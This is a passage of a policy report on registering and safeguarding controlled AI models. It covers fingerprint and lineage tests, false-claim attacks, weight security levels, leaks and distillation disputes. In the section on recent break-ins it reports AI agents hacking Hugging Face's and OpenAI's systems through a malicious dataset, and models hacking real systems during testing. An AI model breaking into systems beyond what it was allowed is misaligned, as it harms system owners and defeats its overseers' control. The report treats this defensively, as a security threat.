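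The results for two other methods were less clear. With Zest, the distance on the dog photographs fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the derivatives' average of 0.095, so whether a false claim succeeded would depend on the threshold. SAC hardly separated derivatives from independent models even before the attack.

There is much less evidence on language models. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports a successful attack on HuRef, a fingerprint that combines a language model's weights with chosen input text. An accuser could make unrelated models look similar by optimising the text. Shao and colleagues tested whether their own fingerprint would recognise two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, but not whether someone could use it for a false claim. There is no known published false-claim attack on the matching-rate test, Stemma's exam questions or the training-order test.

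Stemma keeps only questions on which unrelated models rarely make the original's mistake, but a dishonest accuser could skip that filter and register popular misconceptions. The training-order test assumes that the developer shuffled the training data at random. A dishonest accuser could put difficult text first and easy text last, and many independent models would then assign higher probabilities to the later excerpts. Both attacks would produce a properly dated entry, though nobody is known to have tried either.

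### How a registrar can catch a false entry

The simplest defence is to try the probes on models that cannot be derivatives. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject the entry if they all test as stolen. A registrar of language models could use existing open models instead. Checking 50 of them would take about half an hour at the speed Stemma's developers reported.

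The registrar would have to keep its choice of comparison models secret. An accuser who could query those models, or submit repeated trial entries, could craft probes that don't match them but still match other models. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of requests or charging for them.

An accuser might also target a single competitor. A company's next model often resembles its last one, so probes that fit the current version may well fit the next, even if the accuser committed to them before the new model existed. This is an inference, but it suggests that the comparison set should include the accused company's earlier models, if they are known to be independent of the original.

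A more thorough defence is for the registrar to make the probes itself. With a fingerprint, the registrar can wait until a dispute arises, because the probes come from a finished model. The developer's commitment then has to cover only its name and the model. Waiting saves work on the many models that never lead to a dispute, and it leaves no stored probes to leak. For Stemma, the registrar would need only a few minutes with the original model. If the developer has already submitted probes, the registrar can repeat the published selection procedure and check whether it gives the same probes. For the training-order test, the registrar could supply the random number that determines the shuffle, but only before training begins.

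Even if the registrar makes the probes, an accuser could cheat by training the model they come from to make mistakes that many other models also make. In principle, the accuser could provide a cryptographic proof that it had followed the prescribed procedure, but Liu and colleagues point out that the proof would have to cover the whole of training, which would take an overwhelming amount of computation. Trying the probes on comparison models takes much less computation and would expose many such tricks.

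Shao and colleagues propose changing the fingerprint instead. In their method, FIT-Print, the developer chooses a target pattern, such as a black-and-white logo of 256 squares, and adjusts a set of test pictures until the original model's responses, converted to ones and zeros, reproduce the logo. The developer registers the model, the pictures and the logo. A tester runs the pictures through the suspect model and counts how many squares come out wrong. A cheat now needs pictures that make other people's models produce one particular logo, which is much harder than finding pictures on which the models merely agree.

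FIT-Print identified all 48 derivatives in the main trial and made no false matches in 144 comparisons with independent models. The researchers also attempted a false claim by optimising the pictures on independent models as well as their own, but the independent models still did not reproduce the logo. The models were again image classifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the method resists false claims.

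Language models can have targeted fingerprints too. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes TRAP, a method that finds a string of characters that makes one model give a predetermined answer while other models answer at random. A registrar should still try the string on comparison models, in case the accuser has found one that draws the same answer from many models.

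Zhang, Xu and Zheng's method uses no test inputs, so the accuser cannot choose ones that rig the result. The fingerprint is a set of numbers calculated only from the weights of the model's attention layers, which determine how the model relates each word to the others. These numbers stay the same when someone shuffles the weights without changing the model's behaviour. To calculate them, the tester needs access to the suspect model's weights.

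Other records can support or undermine a claim of ownership. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) notes that proving ownership usually requires evidence beyond the fingerprint, such as training-data records, computing logs or electricity bills. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) calls for a third party to ensure that the secret keys developers plant in their models are unique and not generic. It would treat any claim without a registered key as forged.

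### Where to set the threshold

Liu and colleagues compare three ways of setting the threshold for a match. The table gives the results for the fingerprint based on adversarial examples in the CIFAR-10 trial, where the false claim scored 94.3%.

| Rule | What the registrar has to make or obtain | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among independent models | Several independent models | 28% | Another innocent model may score higher |
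| Lowest score among known derivatives | Several derivatives of a model | 87% | A thief can alter a stolen model until it scores lower |
| Average across both groups | Independent models and derivatives | 57.5% | Both errors remain possible |

Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice. They also argue that the judge should fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any, which would prevent a tester from adjusting it to suit a particular case. To set the threshold, the judge has to do what an accuser would do by training a model, making probes for it, and measuring the scores of derivatives and independent models.

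Such a rehearsal is quick for image classifiers, which took between 11 and 68 minutes each to train in these trials. A registrar could not afford to train several leading language models, but it could use existing models as the independent group and make derivatives by fine-tuning an open model. But a threshold set using smaller open models might not suit a leading closed one, and the registrar would need the controlled model itself to find out.

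FIT-Print can calculate its threshold without any comparison models. If an unrelated model gets each square of the logo right or wrong as if by the toss of a coin, the probability of at most m mistakes in k squares is

P = [C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,m)] / 2^k

where C(k,d) is the number of ways to choose d squares out of k. With 256 squares, a tester who allows up to 80 mistakes should see a false match about once in a billion attempts. The worst derivative in the main trial made about 58.

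The coin-toss assumption was reasonable when the tester could see the classifier's full scores, because independent models did get about half the squares wrong. When the tester could see only the chosen label, independent models got 36.9% wrong on average with one version of the method. If every square had that chance of error independently, an unrelated model would stay within the 80-mistake limit about 3.5% of the time. Shao and colleagues found no false matches in that trial either, but the one-in-a-billion figure no longer applies. Since many commercial services return only an answer, a registrar would still need comparison models to check the formula.

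### Checking the deposit and choosing versions

An accurate fingerprint is useless if it comes from the wrong model. A developer might deposit an old version of the model by mistake, or a weakened one to protect its secrets. Shao and colleagues note that the kind of trusted registrar they need doesn't exist yet, so there is no established procedure for checking a deposit. The methods below are inferences from existing tools.

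One tool is model signing, in which the developer computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is the one the developer signed. Software publishers already do this. For example, the download page for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a tool for comparing models, lists a signed statement for each file, with an entry in a public log called Sigstore. If a developer signed every model file it put into service, the registrar could compare the deposited file's hash with the hashes in the developer's deployment records.

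A signature identifies a file and the holder of the key that signed it. It doesn't show that the developer's servers are running that file, or that the signer trained the model. To confirm what the servers are running, an inspector could hash the file on a server chosen at random, or rely on secure hardware to report what it has loaded.

The registrar could also put the same questions to the deposited model and the public service. An ordinary lineage test would not be enough, because an older version of the model would pass as a close relative. The registrar needs a test that distinguishes versions, such as the gallery of response profiles that Hu and colleagues describe or, better, a direct comparison of token probabilities. It should send the questions through ordinary customer accounts, because a dishonest developer could route a known inspector's questions to the deposited version.

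A mismatch wouldn't prove deception, because commercial services add hidden instructions and safety filters and may run a compressed version of the model. The registrar would need to reproduce these settings before drawing a conclusion.

It should also check that the deposit doesn't belong to somebody else. A company could register a lightly altered copy of a published model and later claim that thousands of products derive from it. Comparing every deposit with a database of open models would catch many such entries.

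Developers update their models often, so a registrar has to decide which versions to record. A model trained from scratch needs its own entry, and so do separately trained small and large versions, because neither descends from the other. Whether a fine-tuned release needs one is less clear. Comparing weights would probably link a stolen release to the model it came from, but fine-tuning can change a model's answers enough to weaken a test that relies on them. The developer should therefore register both the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and each major public release, since a thief might take either.

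If the developer built the controlled model on published weights, the registrar should also record those weights, to help testers tell derivatives of the model from siblings built on the same weights. For minor updates, a commitment alone would be enough. It takes almost no effort to publish and would let the developer prove later which version it had on a given date.

### Cisco's registry of open models

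A working registry of fingerprints already exists for models that anyone can download. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit with fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. By 5 August the catalogue had grown to 184 models (Chang, Shah and colleagues, *Models don’t have passports*, 2026). A user can compare two models or scan one against the whole catalogue.

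The kit first compares the models' architectures. If those don't settle the matter, it measures five features of the weights:

- the geometric relationships between the lists of numbers that represent different tokens;
- the distribution of those lists' magnitudes, which reflects how often words appeared in training;
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes;
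- the way the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- the similarity between corresponding layers' weights.

It combines these into a score between 0 and 1 and leaves out any feature it can't calculate. It ignores similarities between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. At a threshold of 0.70, it classified 107 of the 111 correctly. It recognised all ordinary fine-tuned and compressed derivatives, including those another organisation had released under a new name. Cisco attributes the four failures to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or completely rebuilding a model's vocabulary.

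That explanation may not cover all four errors. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which imply three missed derivatives and one false match. Drastic alteration would not readily explain the false match, which linked two unrelated models. Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to decide how much weight each feature should get, so the kit may do less well on new models.

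Cisco published a definition of derivation with the kit. Two models are related only if a chain of derivation connects their weights, through further training, distillation, a mechanical change such as compression or merging, exact copying, or any combination of these. Sharing an architecture, tokenizer, training objective or family name doesn't make two models related, and neither does successfully reproducing one from scratch. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B are unrelated under this definition, despite their names.

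Under the kit's instructions, a sufficiently close match in architecture counts as a "Confirmed Match", even though architecture alone proves nothing under the definition. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by using only the score from the five weight features, and a registrar of controlled models should probably do the same.

The definition counts formal distillation from a teacher model as derivation, but Chang and colleagues explain that training on text generated by another model does not count by itself. The large-scale harvesting of answers from American models could therefore fall into either category. A law that controlled access would have to settle whether such harvesting counts as derivation before a registrar could say what a match meant.

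To establish that two models are related, Cisco requires documentation from the publisher that names the parent, verification of the model files, or an authoritative analysis by a third party. If the evidence is ambiguous, it presumes that the models are independent, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate harm, while other checks can catch a missed derivative later. This rule is sensible for accusations, but a leaked controlled model may not get a later check, so a government might reasonably investigate on weaker evidence than it would need to impose a penalty.

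Cisco calls the kit's results strong evidence but "not absolute proof", and warns users not to treat the scores as legal proof of lineage. The study by Chang and colleagues shows why. It examined the chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The study used Cisco's catalogue and another from the company VAIL, which contains behavioural fingerprints of 1,159 models.

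Qwen models made up a larger share of the nearest neighbours of Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry than chance would predict, averaging 20.9% against an expected 12.0% in Cisco's catalogue and 28.1% against 14.9% in VAIL's. But at least one of these Nemotron models had no Qwen model among its 100 nearest neighbours in VAIL's catalogue. Nemotron models that NVIDIA had built on its own weights also resembled Qwen more than expected in VAIL's catalogue (20.4%), but not in Cisco's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance in behaviour, but the study could not separate this from other causes.

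Outsiders can check Cisco's entries, which is the most important difference from a registry of controlled models. Anyone who doubts a fingerprint can download the model, run the kit and compare the results. With a controlled model, only the custodian and anyone it gives access to can make this comparison, so the registrar has to provide the checks that the public provides for open models. The kit also works only when the tester has the suspect model's weights.

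### Registries that hold only descriptions

Most policy proposals for model registries don't involve weights or fingerprints. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries that would record facts about the most advanced models, including their architecture, size, and the computing power and data used in training. Chang and colleagues discuss a "model bill of materials", which would list a model's parent, any merges, its main datasets, the models used to teach it or generate its training data, and the organisations that can still update it.

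Such a register is much safer to hold, because a thief who copied it would learn about the model but couldn't run it. It can also record things that a lineage test can't recover, such as who had access and under what licence. But it depends on the developer's honesty. A company that has hidden a model's origin will not register the true parent, and the description gives an investigator nothing to compare with the suspect model.

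A description is still useful because somebody can test it. If a developer declares that it trained a model from scratch and a lineage test then links the model to a controlled one, the authorities have a specific declaration to investigate. A government could also store a dated commitment to the model's weights with each description. This would take only 32 more bytes per model, and if the developer ever had to produce the weights, a tester could confirm that they were the ones described.

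## What it takes to keep the reference material secure

A model's weights are the most dangerous thing for a custodian to lose. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, they are an attractive target because training a model is so expensive. Developers had reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. Anyone with the finished weights and the architecture would need only computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens. They could also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

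The other material a custodian might hold is less dangerous. Most entries in the table are inferences from what each file contains.

| Material | What a thief gains | Can the custodian repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | The whole model, to run and alter freely | No |
| Query access | Use of the model, and answers for training another one | Partly, by cancelling the access, but the thief keeps the answers |
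| Stored weight features | Details of the model's design, and knowledge of what the test measures | Partly, by measuring other features of the weights |
| Probes and expected answers | A chance to prepare a derivative for the test | Usually, by making new probes, if somebody still has the model |
| Training-order record | Trade secrets about the training data | No, although the test can still use fresh excerpts |

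### What answers and measurements give away

In 2024 RAND listed distillation and extraction (working out a model from its answers) among 38 ways to steal or copy a model. The experts it interviewed agreed that the feasibility of these two methods was very uncertain. There is less doubt about distillation now that three US security agencies have warned that six firms based in China used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

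A tester's account could be worth more to a thief than a customer's, because Stemma needs next-token scores that commercial services usually withhold. These scores can reveal part of the model's design. A language model calculates its scores for every possible next token from a shorter list of internal numbers. In the standard formula, which *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* sets out, the scores before conversion to probabilities are

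scores = W × h + b

where h is the internal list, and W and b are part of the weights. Suppose a model has 100,000 possible tokens and 10,000 numbers in h. However many prompts someone tries, the full lists of scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways. Anyone who collects slightly more than 10,000 full lists can therefore work out the length of h and learn something about W. The rest of the model stays hidden. The custodian can prevent even this leak by returning only the scores that the test requires, which for Stemma are the four for A, B, C and D.

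Stored fingerprints are far too small to contain a model. Stemma's 40 expected answers, with four options each, amount to at most 80 bits, while a trillion weights at two bytes each take up 16 trillion bits. Cisco's kit stores thousands of measurements per model, according to its download page on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models and datasets. Those are also far too few to reconstruct a typical large model's billions of weights. But some are listed layer by layer, so a similar file for a closed model would reveal how many layers it has. Keeping one complete layer would reveal more, including millions of the actual weights.

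Stolen probes are mainly useful for evading fingerprint tests. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* says outsiders should find it hard to detect, remove or suppress a fingerprint without inside knowledge, and a leaked set of probes gives them that knowledge. There is little public evidence on how well evasion works after a leak, so a custodian should assume that a leaked set is no longer reliable.

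Testing a service abroad can also expose the probes, because the tester has to send them to the operator, who can record them but doesn't see the expected answers. A cautious tester would therefore use a new set of probes for each operator who might try to evade the test.

The gallery of response profiles is especially vulnerable to leaks because every model is given the same 20 instructions. If those instructions leak, the custodian must question every model again. Hu and colleagues collected 640 answers from each of the 115 models in their gallery, or 73,600 in total.

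A training-order record would be harder to replace, because a model has only one training history. A later RAND study looked at the theft of algorithmic insights, meaning what developers know about building better models. It found these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread throughout an organisation, and it identified 44 ways to attack them. An ordered record of the training data would put some of this knowledge in a single file.

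### Storing a model and running it

At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. The custodian could encrypt the drive, keep it off any network, and lock it in a safe. Developers can't isolate their working copies as completely because, as RAND points out, customers expect the model to be available online. The reference copy may therefore be easier to guard than the developer's working copies.

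Running the model is much more demanding. Normally, all the weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone would fill ten. Answering questions takes additional memory, so the custodian would need more than ten accelerators, linked together in a guarded room with enough power and cooling.

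If only next-token scores are needed, one accelerator could probably compute them by loading the model one layer at a time and passing all the questions through each layer before loading the next. By a rough calculation, making a Stemma fingerprint this way would take a few hours. Generating written replies this way would be impractical, because the model produces them one token at a time and would have to be reloaded for each token.

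The weights are also more exposed while the model is running, because accelerators have to decrypt them to do the calculations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires physical protection against tampering with the chips. It notes that the defences in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor, and that commercial chips' security designs don't cover physical attacks. Sealed computing, which keeps data hidden from whoever operates the machine, therefore doesn't yet fully protect the weights.

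### RAND's security levels

The five security levels in RAND's 2024 report have become the usual scale for discussing how well model weights are protected. A system at SL1 can stop amateurs at best. SL2 requires a company to apply ordinary good practice thoroughly, but it is not meant to stop insiders. SL3 to SL5 matter most for a controlled model.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of safeguards | Independent layers of defence |
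|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines; approval by several people for sensitive access | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network; supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

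RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND itself judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

More recent assessments suggest that the leading developers are around SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them broadly at that level, although it notes that Anthropic has adopted or partly adopted a few SL4 measures. Lisa Thiergart, who helped write the SL5 draft, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' judgements, and Thiergart said no public source confirmed hers.

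The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that developers' current best practice falls short of SL5. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an undated commentary, argues that Anthropic and its competitors are not on course to prevent theft by states by 2027. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

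These assessments cover companies, and we know of no comparable public rating of a government testing institute. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence, so an institute with access to such facilities would start closer to meeting it. But RAND also notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches.

Even good security for weights may not protect a fingerprint. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model. At one megabit per second, 2 terabytes would take about 185 days to copy, which gives the custodian time to notice. Eight compressed response profiles of four kilobytes each would take about a quarter of a second. The researchers acknowledge in their draft that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The custodian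 therefore has to protect fingerprints by restricting who can read them.

### The risk from extra copies

RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a distinct route for thieves, and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems from SL2 upwards. A custodian who takes a reference copy adds another place to attack. If each of n holders has the same independent chance p of suffering a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

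1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

The table assumes a 2% annual risk for each holder. This figure is illustrative because nobody has a reliable estimate of the real risk.

| Number of holders | Chance of theft in one year | Chance of theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 33% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 64% |

Holders are unlikely to be equally secure, and the weakest can account for most of the risk. If four holders each have a 0.5% annual chance of a breach and a fifth has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 6.9%, compared with 2.0% without the fifth. An international arrangement that let every member state keep a copy would therefore be less secure than one in which only the least careful member kept a copy.

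The risks may not be independent either. If all the holders use the same chips and software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. If each holder's individual risk stays the same, this makes simultaneous thefts more likely, but it makes the chance of at least one theft, which is enough to compromise a secret, lower than the table suggests.

### Recent leaks and break-ins

Outsiders with legitimate access have caused some of the best-documented leaks. The Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024 as Miqu-70B came from an employee of a business partner with early access, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most restricted model, on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model, but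 the essay does not report that it stole the weights. In March Anthropic had also exposed information about the model through a misconfigured publishing system, and accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

A custodian would resemble that partner or contractor, as another organisation with special access to a model it didn't build.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how a company that hosts models can be attacked. AI agents run by OpenAI broke into its production systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, when it didn't yet know which model was behind it.

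Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and its checks of its published software found nothing wrong. It was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

Later accounts describe the intrusion in more detail. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had run their own code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached a database and five customer datasets, which appeared to contain material related to AI benchmarks. None of these lists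 includes a model's weights. But the first announcement came before anyone knew the full extent of the damage, and a custodian could easily be just as unsure whether a reference was still secret.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's systems processed automatically. Lineage testers face a similar risk, because a suspect model's weights may come from someone with a motive to sabotage the test. The tester should first open the weight files on a machine with no connection to the reference copy, and pass on only the numbers needed for the comparison.

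Axios reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models, too, hacked real systems during testing. A custodian running a controlled model with strong hacking skills therefore has to guard against the model as well as thieves. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider, but their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

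### Altered references

Tampering can reverse a test's result even if nothing is stolen. If someone replaces the reference copy with an unrelated model, a real derivative will no longer match it. If they replace it with an innocent company's model, that company's products will match. Tampering with a fingerprint can take only a small change, such as replacing Stemma's 40 expected answers with a competitor's answers, which would make the competitor's model match.

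The commitment published at registration reveals such a change, but only if the tester checks the file against it before each test. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 2-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes. The commitment must also be stored where the custodian's staff can't edit it, or they could change both the file and the commitment.

Cisco's fingerprints are on Hugging Face. Cisco's kit can check the downloaded archive against a fixed SHA-256 hash, but the check is optional. Dubach says the agents in the July break-in obtained write permissions, and stresses that they may have been able to change software even though no change was released. There is no evidence that they touched Cisco's archive, but anyone who skipped the hash check was relying entirely on Hugging Face's security.

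A correct reference can also give a wrong result if someone alters the testing software or the comparison models. A careful custodian would therefore make several checks:

- compare the hashes of the reference, the software and the comparison models with published values;
- compare the whole system regularly with a clean baseline, as RAND recommends from SL3;
- allow only tested and signed software to run near the weights, as the SL5 draft requires;
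- run the test on a known derivative and several unrelated models before using it on a suspect.

The last check is inferred from ordinary laboratory practice. It would expose most swapped references even if the hash check missed them, because the known derivative would no longer match the reference.

### Insiders, years of storage and new versions

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A custodian should find it easier than a developer to keep the number low, because the custodian has no researchers improving the model and no customers to serve.

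Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting, two-person approval for critical operations, and a second person present in the most sensitive areas. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. A custodian should also apply the two-person rule to changes to fingerprints and test settings, because an insider could alter these to clear a suspect without copying the weights.

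The custodian may have to maintain these precautions for years, against attackers whose tools keep improving. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A system that was secure when the model arrived may not stay secure. If the developer later publishes the weights, the custodian no longer needs to keep the reference secret but still has to protect it from alteration while disputes remain open.

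The reference could also be lost during long storage. At SL5, RAND rules out any back-up method for recovering an encryption key, so a custodian who lost the key could no longer open the file. A second copy under another key would protect against this but give thieves another target. One way to reduce both risks is to split the key among several holders, so that opening the file takes several of them but not all.

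The number of models will also grow. Developers use many versions internally that they never release, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers keep an inventory of them. Some of these versions have no safeguards, and researchers have trained others to behave badly. Fifty versions of a trillion-weight model would need only 100 terabytes of storage, but every full copy would need the same protection.

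A comparison of weights would probably link a stolen version to its base model, so a custodian could hold fewer full copies by keeping the base model in full and only fingerprints of the versions made from it. But the custodian then couldn't make new behavioural probes for a particular version without getting a copy from the developer, who may have deleted it. A stolen base model would also be dangerous, since it usually hasn't had the safety training that developers add before release.

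## The developer as keeper and tester

The simplest arrangement leaves a controlled model with the company that made it. No published rule sets up such a scheme, but the design of the tests suggests how it would run:

1. The developer keeps the weights, the intermediate copies from training and the record of the training order under its own security.
2. It publishes a dated commitment to the model when training ends.
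3. When the developer or a government suspects a product, the developer makes new probes, picks comparison models and questions the product. If the product's weights are public, it compares those too.
4. It sends the probes, the answers and the scores to the licensing authority, which decides whether to act.

### What the developer does best

Nobody has to send the model anywhere, so this arrangement avoids the added risk of theft that comes with an extra copy.

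The developer can also run tests that nobody else can. Only it has the full training order, and the intermediate copies and staff needed for the short-text version of the training-order test. It also has the machines to run the model whenever a set of probes leaks.

The developer's best evidence of distillation may be its account records rather than a lineage test, because the records may show who collected a model's answers and when, which a match can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company caught MiniMax, a Chinese developer, harvesting Claude's answers before MiniMax had released the model it was training on them. An outside tester would have had no model to examine at that stage. The paper also reports that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

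### Accusing a rival

A developer can benefit when the authorities act against a competitor. No developer is known to have reported a formal lineage test to an export authority, but several have publicly accused competitors of distillation. Those cases suggest how much outsiders can check when the accuser holds the evidence.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China. The memo alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI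 had not explained its evidence in detail. DeepSeek had not commented publicly by 23 February. Google complained the same month of a campaign that sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic published more detail when, on 23 February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It gave a figure for each company (over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million), listed the skills each was after, and included an approximation of one typical prompt. It traced the accounts through internet addresses and the technical details attached to requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. But it didn't publish the logs, so readers couldn't check the tracing. Anthropic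 added that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This corroborates the accusation, but Anthropic didn't name the partners, and some of them may, like Anthropic, compete with the accused companies. CNN's report on the accusation included no reply from any of the three companies.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Uren (2026) dates to between 22 April and 5 June. The public learned of it from a letter that Reuters had seen. When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Their expert, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. He had no logs to examine, so he attacked the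 motive.

The next accusation came on 22 July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, including Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who objected that officials had offered no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new model in 15 days. But customers had also had Fable 5 briefly before its suspension on 12 June, and a developer can add distilled answers late in training, so the release dates are weak evidence against distillation.

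On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of using a particular technique to expose its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI had seen up to 16,000 requests using the technique on 24 and 25 July, and eventually found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. It had shut the campaign down by 28 July. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) adds that OpenAI couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, and tied only a core of the activity to Moonshot. Moonshot had not responded publicly when The Register covered the story, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema”*.

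To show that a rival's model is a derivative, an accuser has to establish that the rival collected answers from the accuser's model and trained its own model on them. The published evidence is nearly all about collection. Anthropic's February post doesn't describe any comparison between Claude and the accused companies' models, and the press accounts of OpenAI's report don't describe a comparison of this kind either. Business Today raises the possibility that the campaign helped Moonshot train Kimi K3, but the campaign peaked more than a week after K3's release, so the requests made at the peak could only have helped a later model.

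An outside study found Kimi K3 far more likely than comparable open models to reproduce passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*. Joachim Schaeffer, whose research implicated Moonshot, told The Stack in *Stolen valor* that there was no proof, only behaviour consistent with distillation.

Some evidence of training is public. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Their account is much better evidence of descent than an accuser's traffic figures, but only because they volunteered it. It doesn't show that any of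 the accused companies ran a covert campaign.

China has mostly defended distillation as legitimate. Its Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the American allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several.

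The accusations may be true, and US agencies have made similar ones, but the accusers have an interest in making them. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it already supported and which hamper the companies it was accusing. The penalties could also be heavy. The day after Kratsios's accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

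A formal lineage test would give outsiders more to examine, but a developer could still mislead them by choosing which results to report. Suppose it tests 100 unrelated products with a 1% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the developer reports only that match, the authority sees an impressive score and never hears about the other 99 tests. The developer might not intend to deceive anyone, since companies seldom publicise tests that found nothing. The developer could also register probes designed to match models that aren't derivatives.

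### When a match would hurt the developer

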